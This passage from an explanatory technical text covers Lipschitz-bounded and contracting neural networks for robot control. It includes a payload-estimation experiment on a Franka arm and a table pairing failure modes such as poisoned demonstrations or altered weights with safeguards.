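The way a network enforces its Lipschitz bound matters as well as the size of the bound. Spectral normalisation limits each layer separately, and at bounds of 20 or less it never produced a winning policy. Sandwich layers constrain the network less for the same overall bound, and with a bound of 10 they withstood attacks more than ten times as large as the ordinary network could. The search for attacks was not exhaustive, so a better attack might succeed with smaller changes. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) extends the approach to imitation, using a Lipschitz bound to certify cloned policies against bounded errors in the measured state.

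*BoBDeLaN* uses a contracting REN with a Lipschitz bound of 0.5 to estimate how a payload changes the dynamics of a real Franka arm. A controller uses this estimate to predict motion and choose torques. A filter weakens rapid changes in the measurements before they reach the REN.

The arm picked up dumbbells of 3 kg and 2 kg while the experimenters added oscillations at 5 and 10 Hz to the torque signals. The table compares the REN with an LSTM behind the same filter, giving each network's error as a percentage of the error of a controller that ignores the payload.

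| Velocity error | Without added disturbance | With added disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| REN | 88% | 116% |
| LSTM | 149% | 665% |

Without the disturbance, the position error was 45% for the LSTM and 78% for the REN, so the REN's robustness came with some loss of accuracy. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of contraction from that of the Lipschitz bound, because the REN had both.

With the published settings for a 2 Hz filter, the filter reduces a 5 Hz disturbance to about 14% of its original size before it reaches the REN, but passes a constant sensor error in full. It also takes about 0.3 seconds to pass on 90% of a sudden change, such as picking up a dumbbell. The bound covers the payload estimate, but *BoBDeLaN* does not guarantee that the closed loop is stable. In simulations with payloads heavier than those in training, the torque limits were five times as high, so those results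 are weak evidence of how the robot behaves when its motors saturate.

### Failures and safeguards

| Failure | Does contraction cover it? | Additional safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar start or brief push | Yes, for the plan | A controller that makes the robot converge too |
| Wrong path or destination | No | Tests against the intended task |
| Altered weights | Divergence only, and only if the change is to the free numbers | Signed files and a check at start-up |
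| Poisoned demonstrations | It excludes a hidden second goal if the policy has no input | Data checks and a Lipschitz bound on the camera network |
| Need for several goals or a cycle | No, it rules them out without an input | A reliable target signal or a clock |
| Collision | Only if $Kd$ is below the clearance | Obstacle avoidance for the whole arm and an emergency stop |
| Rotation near 180° | No | A reference orientation near the task |
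| Coarse solver steps | No, for a continuous-time policy | Smaller or implicit steps, or a discrete-time network |
| Delay | No | Fixed computing time and a limit on feedback gain |
| Motor limits | No | A check of which pushes the motors can correct |
| Contact | No | Force limits and passivity |
| Constant perception error | No | Calibration or a second sensor |
| Noise and adversarial inputs | No | A Lipschitz bound and filtering |
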